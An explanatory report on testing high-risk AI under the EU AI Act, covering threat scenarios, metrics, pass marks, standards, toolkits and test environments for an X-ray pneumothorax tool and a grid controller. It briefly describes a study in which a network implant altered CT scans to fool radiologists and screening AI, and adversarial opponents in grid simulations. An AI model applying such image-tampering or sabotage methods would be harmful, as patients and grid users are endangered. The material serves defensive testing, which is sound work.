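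A catalogue entry is still too general to test until the team adds who the attacker is, what access they have, what they change and what harm follows. In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues worked out such a case for CT scans, using a neural network to add or remove signs of lung cancer. The altered scans deceived radiologists and a screening AI in most cases. With a hospital's permission, they also hid a small device on its network and intercepted scans. An equivalent attack on the X-ray tool would erase the edge of the collapsed lung before the image reached the tool. Neither ATLAS nor OWASP gives a hospital the probability of such an attack, so the team has to estimate it.

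### Incident records and experts

Past incidents can suggest scenarios to test, but the lack of a recorded incident is weak grounds for leaving a scenario out. The US Food and Drug Administration's MAUDE database contains reports of medical device malfunctions and injuries, and the AI Incident Database collects cases mainly from the press, but both miss many incidents. For example, if a tool fails to flag a collapsed lung, the case looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis unless someone checks the tool's log.

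Research on existing models can reveal problems that nobody has reported. In 2020 Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs in a public collection of X-rays. Many of the patients had already been treated with a chest drain. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise the drain. An emergency department needs the tool for patients who have not yet been treated.

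*Recital 65* of the Act encourages providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The choice of experts matters because each profession notices different failures. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites an American task group's finding that errors in radiation therapy came more often from workflow and process than from equipment and software. AI engineers alone would probably miss many of the workflow and process errors.

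*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* describes a sensible way to divide the work. Four medical physicists led the analysis. Two other medical physicists and two radiation therapists who worked with the machine contributed their knowledge of the clinic, and other staff joined when necessary. For the X-ray tool, the group should include a radiographer, an emergency doctor and someone who runs the hospital network. It helps if they write down their scenarios separately before they meet, because a senior colleague's first suggestion can steer the whole discussion.

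### From a description to a runnable case

"A car cuts in" is not yet a test, because it does not specify how fast or how close. Engineers in automated driving have developed the most systematic way to fill in such details. PEGASUS, a German research project that ended in 2019, used three levels. A functional scenario describes the event in words, a logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each. With illustrative numbers, a motorway cut-in looks like this:

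| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Functional | A slower car moves into the lane just ahead of the test car |
| Logical | Test car at 60–130 km/h; other car 10–60 km/h slower; gap of 5–80 m; sideways speed of 0.3–2 m/s |
| Concrete | Test car at 110 km/h; other car 36 km/h slower; gap of 12 m; sideways speed of 1 m/s |

Only concrete scenarios can run on a simulator or a track. Ten values for each of the four parameters give 10,000 concrete scenarios, and adding three levels of rain gives 30,000. Test teams therefore use search methods to find the rare failures within the parameter ranges.

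Scenario databases such as Safety Pool in the UK and StreetWise in the Netherlands help set the ranges. They collect scenarios from sources such as traffic recordings and accident data. The recordings also show how often each value occurs, so a team can tell an everyday cut-in from an extreme one. The EU project SUNRISE has worked on linking databases, and common file formats let different simulators run the same case.

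A regulator can then draw a line through a logical scenario. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, does so for the cut-in. The system must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured as the other car enters the lane, is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the speed difference in metres per second. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 6) metres to lose that difference, and dividing this distance by v gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes take full effect. For a difference of 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, the threshold is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The system must therefore avoid a collision in the concrete case above, with its gap of 12 metres, but at 11 metres a collision would not count as a failure under this rule. The rule also assumes that the other car holds its speed and that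 its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle forum scheduled for a vote in June 2026, relies less on such formulas. The manufacturer must derive normal, critical and failure scenarios from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, then justify its choice in a safety case. The authority audits the safety case and checks it with tests.

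Medical AI has no scenario databases on this scale, but the three levels still apply. "Portable X-ray of a patient lying down" is a functional scenario. It becomes a logical scenario once the team gives ranges for the patient's angle, the size of the collapse and the exposure setting, and a concrete one once the team picks the images.

### Shortening the list

These methods easily produce more scenarios than a provider can test. AESIA's *Risk management guideline* (2025), which grew out of Spain's pilot sandbox, describes a simple way to rank them. The team rates impact from 1 to 5 and probability from 1 to 3, multiplies the two, and compares the result with a threshold set beforehand. In AESIA's example, an AI system that helps to decide promotions might leak employees' personal data. This risk has an impact of 4 and a probability of 3, so it scores 12, above the threshold of 4. Access controls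 reduce the score to 4, which AESIA treats as acceptable.

AESIA admits that the ratings are subjective. Multiplying them can also give a potentially fatal risk a lower score than a minor one. With a threshold of 4, a high-impact risk that the team considers unlikely scores 4 × 1 = 4 and passes, while a low-impact risk that is very likely scores 2 × 3 = 6 and does not. A team should keep a potentially fatal scenario on the list until it has evidence, not just an impression, that the scenario is unlikely.

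The probability rating also combines three things, which multiply to give the probability of harm: how often the situation arises (exposure), how often the system fails in it, and how often nobody catches the failure in time. Before the test, the team can estimate exposure from hospital records and ask staff how they would notice a failure. Failure modes and effects analysis, an older method that is common in radiotherapy, has a separate score for how easily staff can detect a failure. But the test is supposed to measure the system's failure rate. If developers rate it low because they trust their model, they may remove the tests that could prove them wrong. Ranking scenarios by severity, exposure and the chance that nobody notices a failure in time is safer.

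A ranking can still leave gaps, because similar scenarios tend to get similar scores. The team should therefore check the shortened list against the conditions in which the provider intends the system to operate, such as the type of X-ray machine, the patient's position and the patient's age. Testing every combination is rarely possible. Five conditions with three values each give 243 combinations, but 11 well-chosen ones are enough to include every pair of values from any two conditions. Those 11 tests could still miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions are present at once.

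Finally, the facility should keep some scenarios secret from the provider, as the Karolinska Institute does with its test data. A provider that knows the cases can adjust its system to them, even without meaning to cheat. The provider should know the kinds of scenario and the pass marks, so that it can prepare fairly, but not the exact images, speeds or attack routes. A secret case loses much of its value once the provider has seen the detailed results, so the facility has to replace it regularly. The AI Act does not require secret scenarios, so the provider and the facility have to agree on them in their contract or sandbox plan.

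### Who decides

Outside a sandbox, the provider chooses the threat scenarios, although a notified body may later object to the choice. This gives the provider considerable influence over what the test can reveal. In a sandbox, more people have a say. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider and independent technical experts define the test objectives together. The experts would then choose the types of test, with the competent authority coordinating, and link them to recognised methods. The authority would also review the sandbox plan. The proposal has no legal force, but it would give people who did not build the system a role before the first test.

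Getting facilities to agree on scenarios is harder. If two hospitals test rival X-ray tools on different scenarios, nobody can compare the results. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) describe open-source software that could help in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*. It has a shared catalogue of tests that outsiders can add to, and it converts results from different tools into a common format. They used parts of the software in a real sandbox project, where it contributed to the exit report. They did not try the functions for tailoring tests to a project or adding new ones, so the pilot offers little evidence that facilities would settle on the same scenarios.

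Buscemi and colleagues also argue that nobody can fix metrics, thresholds and test methods in advance for every sector. They contrast their approach with COMPL-AI, a fixed set of 27 benchmarks for language models. A fixed set makes results comparable, but benchmarks for language models can't be used to test an X-ray tool. A reasonable compromise would be a small core of compulsory scenarios for each type of product, to which every facility adds local ones. The facilities would need to agree on the core scenarios' functional descriptions and parameter ranges, and number each version. They could still use different images, which would protect patients' data and make it harder for developers to tune their systems to the test.

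### From eight scenarios to four

For the X-ray tool, a team might choose the eight scenarios below. The ratings use AESIA's scales and are illustrative. A real team would base them on the hospital's own records.

| Scenario | Main source | Impact (1–5) | Probability (1–3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable X-ray of a patient lying down | SOTIF | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Collapsed lung without a chest drain | Published research | 4 | 3 | 12 |
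| Doctor trusts a missing flag and overlooks the collapse | STPA | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Doctor ignores a correct flag after many false ones | STPA | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hospital installs an unfamiliar scanner | Article 15 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Lost connection delays the flag | STPA | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Intruder alters the image | ATLAS | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Doctor uses the tool on a child | Article 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

If the facility has time for four scenarios, choosing the four with the highest scores would be a mistake. That selection would leave out equipment changes and attacks, although Article 15 covers both. It would also use one of the four places for a condition that the team can build into the other scenarios.

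The portable X-ray scenario stays, because the patients are often very ill and the images are difficult to read. In this scenario and the others, the team should use mostly patients without a chest drain, so the drain no longer needs a separate scenario. The images should cover small and large lung collapses and come with a CT scan as a reference. The team could look for patients who had the CT scan for another reason, so that the sample isn't limited to severe cases.

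Another scenario to keep is the doctor who sees no flag from the AI and assumes the image is normal. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct assessment in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%. Junior doctors also have the most to gain from a good tool. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* reports that AI assistance helped junior readers in particular, and that they are often the first to see the image.

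The test should therefore include doctors at several levels of experience, who read some images with the tool and comparable ones without it. The cases should include some in which the tool misses a clear collapse. In others, the team can cut the connection and watch whether the doctor notices that no result has arrived or assumes that the tool found nothing wrong. This tests the most dangerous effect of a lost connection. The provider can check the technical side, such as whether the tool shows an error message, in its own office.

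The unfamiliar scanner is worth including because a change of equipment could affect every patient from the day of installation. The team can test for this by running images of comparable patients from several makes of scanner through the tool. A make that the facility does not disclose to the provider would also suit the secret reserve well.

The fourth scenario chosen is the altered image, despite its low score. Attackers choose when and whom to attack, so a lack of past incidents is weak evidence that none will occur. Only this scenario would show whether the tool and the network detect a change to the image. The test should be run in a cyber range with copies of real images, and a radiologist should judge whether the alterations would deceive a colleague.

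False flags are a serious problem, but the team should study how doctors get used to them in a supervised trial on the ward, not in a short test. Doctors might take weeks to start ignoring a tool that raises too many. *Impact of AI Assistance* cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which algorithms found 87% of collapsed lungs and correctly cleared 95% of patients without one. If 2 in 100 patients had a collapsed lung, a tool with those rates would raise about 17 correct flags and 49 false ones per 1,000 patients. Some models are much worse. *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested two on 2,000 images, half of which showed a collapsed lung. The more sensitive model found 88% of the collapses, but its precision of 55% implies that it also flagged about 72% of the images without one.

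The child's X-ray scores exactly 4 and would pass AESIA's example threshold, but Article 9 still requires the provider to consider it. A simple solution is to make the tool reject images when the patient's recorded age is below the limit. The provider can test this without a shared facility, including cases where the age is missing or wrong. It should record this decision in its risk management file, along with its reasons for leaving the other three scenarios out of the facility's programme, so that the notified body can challenge them.

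## Choosing metrics and pass marks that can be compared

A threat scenario describes what will happen in a test, but someone still has to decide what to measure and what result is good enough. If the X-ray tool finds 88 out of 100 collapsed lungs, nobody can say whether it passed without a pass mark. Other hospitals can use the result only if they know exactly how the testers calculated it.

### Fixing the pass mark before the test

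Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. A sensible reading is a required success rate and how confident the provider must be that the system meets it, such as "finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs, with 95% confidence". Without the confidence requirement, a system could pass by luck. A tool that finds only 80% of collapsed lungs has a 38% chance of finding at least nine out of ten in a test.

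Fixing the metrics in advance matters because otherwise a provider can make a weak system look good without falsifying anything. An X-ray tool typically gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and flags those above a cut-off that the provider chooses. A lower cut-off catches more collapses but produces more false flags. Someone who has already seen the results can pick the cut-off, metric or patient group that makes the tool look best. Suppose an inadequate tool has a 5% chance of passing each of ten independent measures by luck. A team that chooses its measure afterwards has about a 40% chance of finding at least one pass to report.

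Clinical research has had this problem for decades, and written plans have not solved it. In a project that began in 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the outcomes the researchers had planned to measure. Only nine trials reported them correctly. The others left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so, with 357 additions in total.

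Article 9 does not require the provider to give its plan to anyone before the test. The technical documentation must contain dated and signed test reports, but these might not show when the provider set the pass mark. A provider can prove the date by sending its plan to the testing facility, notified body or competent authority before the test. If it later finds that the metric was a poor choice, it can change the metric, declare the change and repeat the test on new cases.

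### The same tool in two hospitals

Two figures describe how accurately a tool sorts patients. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose the X-ray tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients. Hospital A receives many accident victims, so 10% of its patients have a collapsed lung, compared with 1% at hospital B.

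| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| False flags | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 15% |
| Share of all patients sorted correctly | 94.5% | 95.0% |

The share of flags that are right is called the positive predictive value, or precision. With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p (the share of patients who have the condition), it is

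s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Both hospitals could publish honest figures, and a reader would think they had tested different products. Doctors in hospital B would check six or seven flagged images for every real collapse.

Overall accuracy, in the last row of the table, is even less useful. In hospital B, a tool that never raised a flag would sort 99% of patients correctly, more than the real tool does. Accuracy is a poor metric for any rare event, including most of the accidents that safety tests are meant to prevent.

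A facility can prevent much of this confusion by publishing four counts: correct flags, false flags, missed collapses and correctly unflagged patients. Anyone can then calculate sensitivity and specificity, and combine them with their own hospital's prevalence to estimate what share of flags would be right there. They cannot do this if the facility reports only that 67% of flags were right.

Sensitivity and specificity carry over from one hospital to another better than precision does, but they can change too. A trauma centre may see larger lung collapses, which are easier to find. One test team may use CT scans to establish who had a collapsed lung, while another relies on a single radiologist's opinion. The provider may also have adjusted the cut-off. Article 15 requires the provider to state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but a hospital comparing two products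 also needs to know how severe the test cases were, how they were diagnosed and which cut-off was used.

### Measuring more than accuracy

Calibration is how closely the tool's probabilities match what happens. If the tool gives 100 images a 30% probability of a collapse, about 30 should show one. To measure this, testers group images with similar predictions and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its images that show a collapse. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Testers should not rely on it alone, because a tool that gave every patient in hospital B a probability of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish patients with a collapse from those without.

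Moving a tool between hospitals can also make it poorly calibrated. An image that correctly gets a 50% probability of a collapsed lung in hospital A should get only about 8% in hospital B, even if collapsed lungs look the same in both, because far fewer of hospital B's patients have one. A provider that displays probabilities to doctors therefore has to recalibrate the tool for each type of hospital or show that it does not need to.

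The loss of performance under disturbance is the result in normal conditions minus the result in disturbed conditions, both measured at the same cut-off. If sensitivity falls from 90% on the usual scanner to 81% on an unfamiliar one, the loss is 9 percentage points. A provider could also call this a 10% decline, while a critic could point out that missed cases have nearly doubled, from 10 to 19 in every 100. All three are correct, so the test plan should specify which measure to use. It should also fix the size of the disturbance. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich defined such a scale for everyday photographs, with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. A facility could set up a similar scale for exposure errors in X-rays.

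The usual metric for attacks is the success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Testers should count only images that the tool read correctly before the attack, or its ordinary mistakes will be counted as successful attacks. The rate means little unless the report also states what the attacker knew, how much of the image they could change and how often they could try. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

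Testers usually measure differences between groups with one of the accuracy metrics, such as sensitivity for men minus sensitivity for women. In 2021 Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that AI models for chest X-rays wrongly classified sick patients as healthy more often in groups such as women, Black patients and patients on low incomes. The provider has to choose which difference to limit, because it usually cannot remove all of them. If hospitals A and B were two groups of patients in one hospital, the tool would have equal sensitivity and specificity for both, but a flag would be right 67% of the time in one group and 15% in the other. For a tool meant to find emergencies, a difference in sensitivity is probably more serious, because it means one group waits longer for treatment.

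Human-machine performance is how well people do with the system compared with how well they do without it on similar cases. Testers need this comparison because people can perform poorly even with a good tool. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. If the X-ray tool alone finds 90% of collapses and doctors using it find 87%, the doctors may have wrongly overruled some of its flags.

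Time to recover runs from the start of a disturbance until performance is back within an agreed range. Stopping the measurement too early understates it. Suppose a hospital network fails for an hour while 20 X-rays arrive, and the tool can then process 60 images an hour. New images keep arriving at 20 an hour, so the tool clears the backlog at 40 an hour and needs another 30 minutes. A provider that stopped measuring when the connection returned would report 60 minutes instead of 90. EU rules already give a comparable figure for power grids, with 15 minutes to restore the frequency in continental Europe.

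### Deriving a pass mark

Article 9 also requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, but the Act gives no numerical threshold. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis, looks for the standard in the Act's terms, such as whether controls are "appropriate" and in line with the "state of the art". A test team needs a more definite standard, and can set one by working backwards from the level of harm that people would tolerate.

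Safety regulators outside AI have put figures on acceptable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

For the X-ray tool, suppose an emergency department takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year and 1% of them, or 200, show a collapsed lung. The hospital decides to accept serious harm to at most one patient a year from collapses that the tool misses. It estimates that doctors overlook a quarter of these, and that one in five overlooked collapses causes serious harm. Each collapse the tool misses therefore causes, on average, 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 cases of serious harm. To stay within the limit of one case a year, the tool may miss at most 20 of the 200 collapses, or 10%, so the pass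 mark for sensitivity is 90%.

The pass mark depends heavily on estimates, including how often doctors using the tool overlook the collapses it misses, which many providers will not have measured. If doctors trust the tool so much that they overlook half of the collapses it misses, it can miss no more than ten a year, and the pass mark rises to 95%. The hospital must also divide its limit of one patient among all the hazards, because if missed flags use it up, nothing remains for network failures or attacks.

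The pass mark for specificity can be based on how many interruptions staff will accept. If they accept three false flags a day, or 1,095 a year, among the 19,800 patients without a collapse, specificity must be at least 94.5%.

Another approach is to base the pass mark on the practice that the system will replace. If doctors without the tool find 85% of collapses within an hour, doctors with the tool should find at least as many. When a system has other advantages, such as speed, researchers often accept a small loss, up to a limit called the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of two percentage points, the tool passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference (the rate with the tool minus the rate without it) is above −2. For automated lane keeping, guidance attached to UN Regulation No. 157 uses a model of a competent and careful human driver, who takes 0.75 seconds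 to start braking after noticing a danger.

A comparison with existing practice is easier to defend to patients than an abstract limit, but few hospitals know how many collapsed lungs their doctors miss. Permitted margins can also add up. If the first tool may be two points worse than the doctors it assists, and each later tool two points worse than the one before, the fifth could be ten points worse than the doctors.

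A fixed limit on harm and a comparison with existing practice can give different results. If late diagnoses now seriously harm three patients a year and would harm two with the tool, the tool fails a limit of one, but rejecting it would leave patients worse off. It seems reasonable to use the comparison to decide whether a hospital may use the tool, and to treat the stricter limit as a target the provider must work towards.

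Pass marks should apply to each scenario, because an average can hide a dangerous result. Suppose a quarter of all collapses occur in patients lying down. If the tool finds 70% of these and 97% of the others, its overall sensitivity is just over 90%. It would pass, although it misses almost a third of the collapses in patients who are often the most ill. For the four scenarios chosen earlier, illustrative pass marks might be:

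| Scenario | Metric | Pass mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient lying down | Sensitivity in this group | At least 90% | Tolerable harm |
| Doctor sees no flag | Share of the tool's missed collapses that doctors find | At least 75% | The estimate used to calculate tolerable harm |
| Unfamiliar scanner | Sensitivity and specificity with the same cut-off | At least 90% and 94.5% | Tolerable harm and staff time |
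| Altered image | Share of alterations that nobody and nothing detects | None in the agreed set | A working digital signature should reveal any change |

The last pass mark depends on the protection the hospital claims to have, not on how often attacks happen. A digital signature is a code that no longer matches if someone changes the image after the scanner signed it, so even one undetected alteration would show that the check does not work. The number of cases the team needs for the other three pass marks is a statistical question.

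### How far European standards have come

Harmonised standards could settle many of these definitions. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026).

CEN and CENELEC then shortened the procedure. National standards bodies normally comment on a draft in an enquiry and later hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows a draft to skip the vote if the enquiry goes well. The drafting committee then deals with the comments in the next version. The time saved is valuable, but providers may have to work with an ambiguous definition found during the enquiry until that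 version appears.

Outsiders also have trouble following how EU standards for AI are developed. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address this on 27 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Transparency matters because a technical choice, such as which error rates must be equal between groups, can also be a choice about who bears the risk.

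EN 18286, on quality management, is so far the only harmonised standard for high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it gained legal effect in October through a Commission decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from BSI, the British standards body, links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which covers the provider's internal procedures. A company can use the standard to organise how it plans, runs and records tests, but not to decide whether a result such as 90% sensitivity is good enough.

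The standards that matter most for metrics are still drafts. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, DIN, shows that accuracy and robustness were originally planned as a single part of a larger standard. They now have separate parts, and DIN opened its national projects for these only on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the accuracy draft covers terminology, requirements and guidance, and is not specific to any sector. The draft may therefore settle how to report sensitivity, but it is unlikely to set a pass mark for detecting collapsed lungs.

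Other drafts deal more directly with particular tests. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, lists European drafts on measuring bias and on evaluating computer vision, the latter of which could apply to X-ray software. It also lists an international series on testing AI and an international standard for measuring the performance of classification systems. Another international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers statistical methods for measuring robustness. Providers can already borrow definitions from such documents, but following them gives no presumption of conformity, so for now providers have to justify their metrics themselves.

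### One format for all results

While the standards are unfinished, software can make test results easier to compare. The most detailed proposal for sandboxes is the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator, which Buscemi and colleagues developed in Luxembourg. They derived eleven requirements for such software from the AI Act, consultations with authorities and their own work as testers.

Users must be able to choose tests for each project, include tools from other developers, add new tests through a fixed interface and store all results in one data model. The software must also run on the provider's own computers, because a hospital, for example, may not be allowed to send patient data elsewhere. It must offer separate views for lawyers and engineers, limit who can see what, and produce reports automatically. To make the evidence trustworthy, it must also be open source, be protected against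 intruders and keep a log that reveals later changes.

A project begins with a questionnaire about the AI system, which a language model uses to write a standardised profile. The technical tester and the provider use the profile to choose tests from a catalogue, and the authority can require a minimum set. The software then sets up the test environment, collects the results and produces reports for different readers. Buscemi and colleagues admit that the language model sometimes assigns a system to the wrong sector. They have not measured how often, so someone has to check the profile before the team relies on it.

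The catalogue has ten integrated tests. Those for language models cover bias, performance in several languages, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), answers based on retrieved documents, and the safety of AI agents. The others cover more traditional machine learning: classification, regression (predicting a quantity), anomaly detection, changes in data over time, and explainability. The classification test could apply to the X-ray tool, but the catalogue has no test designed for medical images.

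To add a test, a developer must connect it to the software, translate its output into the data model, supply a report template and document the test. The documentation is the most useful of these for comparing results, because it must give each metric's unit, range and, where applicable, formula. One facility can then see whether another's "accuracy" means sensitivity or the share of all patients sorted correctly.

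Buscemi and colleagues built the data model by extending an industry standard for software measurements to cover AI systems, datasets, test settings and legal requirements. It can hold automated test results alongside answers from manual checklists. They checked that the results of all ten tests fitted without loss of information, but they have not shown that the data model works for specialised fields.

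A shared format does not by itself make two results comparable. Hospitals A and B could both enter their precision correctly, as 67% and 15%, and a reader would still need the prevalence to see that the tool had performed equally well at both. The model has a place for information about datasets, so an authority could require the prevalence to be entered there. It could also require the cut-off and the method used to establish who was ill.

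The log could also support compliance with Article 9(8). If the provider entered its pass marks before the first run, the authority could check that nobody had changed them afterwards. For now the log covers only two components of the software, and the pilot did not produce a log. The software also records which tests the team selected, so the authority can see which ones the team left out.

### COMPL-AI and AI Verify

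Philipp Guldimann and colleagues translated the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and in 2024 published COMPL-AI, the fixed set of benchmarks for language models. They tested 12 well-known models and found weaknesses in areas such as robustness and fairness. But the scores measure only the model, so a hospital that wanted a language model to draft X-ray reports would learn little from them about whether the drafts would omit a collapsed lung.

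AI Verify, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, combines automated tests with checks of how a company manages its AI. Buscemi and colleagues consider it the closest to their own software in purpose, since users can select tests and generate reports. They found no documented way for it to convert results from arbitrary outside tools into a common format, and they make the same criticism of COMPL-AI. This is a disadvantage for a sandbox in which a hospital, a cyber range and the provider use different software.

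The Configurator's developers made the comparison and wrote the eleven requirements, so it is unsurprising that their design fits those requirements best. The pilot did not test five of the Configurator's features. COMPL-AI and AI Verify have been available for longer, and an authority that needs a working toolkit now might reasonably start with one of them.

An authority cannot determine from any of the three toolkits whether the X-ray tool is good enough for an emergency department. COMPL-AI produces scores, AI Verify does not set ethical or safety standards, and the Configurator leaves thresholds to each project.

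### Common formulas, local pass marks

Common metrics let a hospital compare rival products, a notified body check results faster, and authorities learn from each other's sandboxes. They also leave providers less room to choose a flattering measure. Under Article 58 of the Act, as Buscemi and colleagues quote it, sandboxes should help develop tools for benchmarking accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Such tools would be of limited use if every sandbox defined those terms differently.

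The case for sector-specific metrics is that the same error can have very different consequences in different settings. Suppose a rival X-ray tool has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 85%. Among 10,000 patients in hospital B, it would miss 3 collapses, compared with 10 for the original tool, but it would raise 1,485 false flags instead of 495. That is about 141 more false flags for each additional collapse found. An emergency department might accept this, since a doctor can dismiss a false flag in seconds. In a screening programme where every flag leads to a CT scan, the same tool could do more harm than good, so no common score could rank the two tools correctly for both settings.

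Some systems also need different units of measurement. A rate per patient suits an X-ray tool, while a car's failures should be counted per kilometre. For a system that keeps a power grid stable, how long a deviation lasts can matter more than the number of errors.

Most of this disagreement would be resolved if standards bodies fixed the formulas and the information that must accompany each result, and left the pass marks to people who know the sector. Sensitivity can be defined the same way everywhere, while radiologists, emergency doctors and patients decide how much of it a hospital needs. Providers should not set the marks alone, because they benefit from low ones. A single European figure for all hospitals would be too strict for some and too lenient for others, as the example of hospitals A and B shows. A sector could instead agree on the method for deriving the mark, including the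 tolerable harm, and let each type of hospital insert its own number of patients and prevalence.

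## Building the test environment, from simulation to live use

Once a provider has scenarios and pass marks, it needs a test environment, which can be anything from a file of old recordings to a working hospital or control room. For safety, test teams usually start with recordings and work towards live use.

This section uses power-grid control as the example for every step. Suppose a company develops an AI system that monitors the lines of a regional grid and, when one is about to overload, switches equipment or changes the output of power stations. The system would probably be high-risk under Annex III.

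### Recorded data

The cheapest test is to run the system on recorded data. A year of grid measurements at five-minute intervals gives 105,120 snapshots. Most of the cost comes from getting access to the data, cleaning it and labelling it.

Recordings from a place the developers never used are especially valuable. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues ran a widely used sepsis-warning model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. In Michigan the model scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

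Grid recordings, like those from the Singapore water plant, show only what happened under the staff's decisions. If the controller opens a switch that the staff left closed, nobody can tell from the recording whether this would have relieved the line or overloaded its neighbour. This limit matters less for an X-ray tool, because its output does not change the image. Recordings also contain few disasters.

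The controller is ready for simulation when it meets its pass marks on data from another period and another region, and handles missing or absurd readings.

### Simulation

In a simulation, the AI system's actions affect what happens next. RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, has released an open-source simulator called Grid2Op. At each five-minute step, the AI receives the state of the grid and may act, and the simulator calculates the new power flows. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too.

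RTE has used the simulator for public competitions, including a 2020 round that Antoine Marot and colleagues analyzed the following year. One track had a grid of 36 substations and 59 lines, and an artificial opponent that disconnected one of ten lines for four hours about once a day, at a time the AI could not predict. A score of 0 meant doing no better than an operator who never acts, and 100 meant completing every test week with reduced energy losses. The winning system, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored about 59. The same team also won on a larger grid with 118 substations and a varying share of renewable power, scoring about 26.

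These scores are useful for ranking the entries, but they were measured against doing nothing, so they do not show whether any entry was better than a trained dispatcher. The ranking also depends on the metric. Suppose controller A gets through 19 of 20 weeks without cutting anyone off, then causes a blackout that leaves 2,000 megawatt-hours of demand unmet. Controller B leaves 20 megawatt-hours unmet in each of five of the 20 weeks. A has the better share of weeks without cuts, 95% to 75%, but is 20 times worse on energy not supplied, a standard measure of grid reliability.

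The opponent in the competition only disconnected lines, and a test programme for a real controller would need other faults and attacks:

| Injected event | What to measure | Simplest suitable environment |
|---|---|---|
| A storm or an attacker disconnects a line | Energy not supplied, minutes of overload | Simulation |
| Two lines fail within an hour | The same, plus the number of further lines lost | Simulation |
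| A sensor freezes, or an attacker alters its readings | Harmful actions before the system or the staff notice | Simulation |
| A circuit breaker ignores a command | Time until the controller detects it and changes its plan | Real hardware attached to a simulator |
| The controller's computer loses its connection | Time until staff have full control | Real hardware attached to a simulator |

An opponent that attacks lines at random is a fairly mild test. Testers can make it harder by training a second AI system to choose the lines and times that most reduce the controller's performance. They should report both results, because random failures resemble the effects of bad weather, while targeted failures resemble sabotage.

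Once a simulator is built, each additional run takes little extra effort, so simulation is the right stage for testing thousands of scenarios. But every simulator leaves something out. Grid2Op, a power-grid simulator, calculates power flows only after they have settled, while a real grid can collapse within seconds as voltage and frequency swing and protective devices trip. A controller that does well in Grid2Op therefore still needs testing in a simulator that models those seconds. Results from either simulator can be trusted only to the extent that it matches measurements from the real grid.

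### Checking the simulator against measurements

On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke apart, and about 7.5 million customers lost power. Dmitry Kosterev, Carson Taylor and William Mittelstadt later reproduced the event in the planners' simulator. The simulated power swings died away, but the recorded ones had grown until the grid split. The engineers had to correct several parts of the model, including how it represented customers' demand, before it reproduced the blackout. North American rules now require planners to compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every two years.

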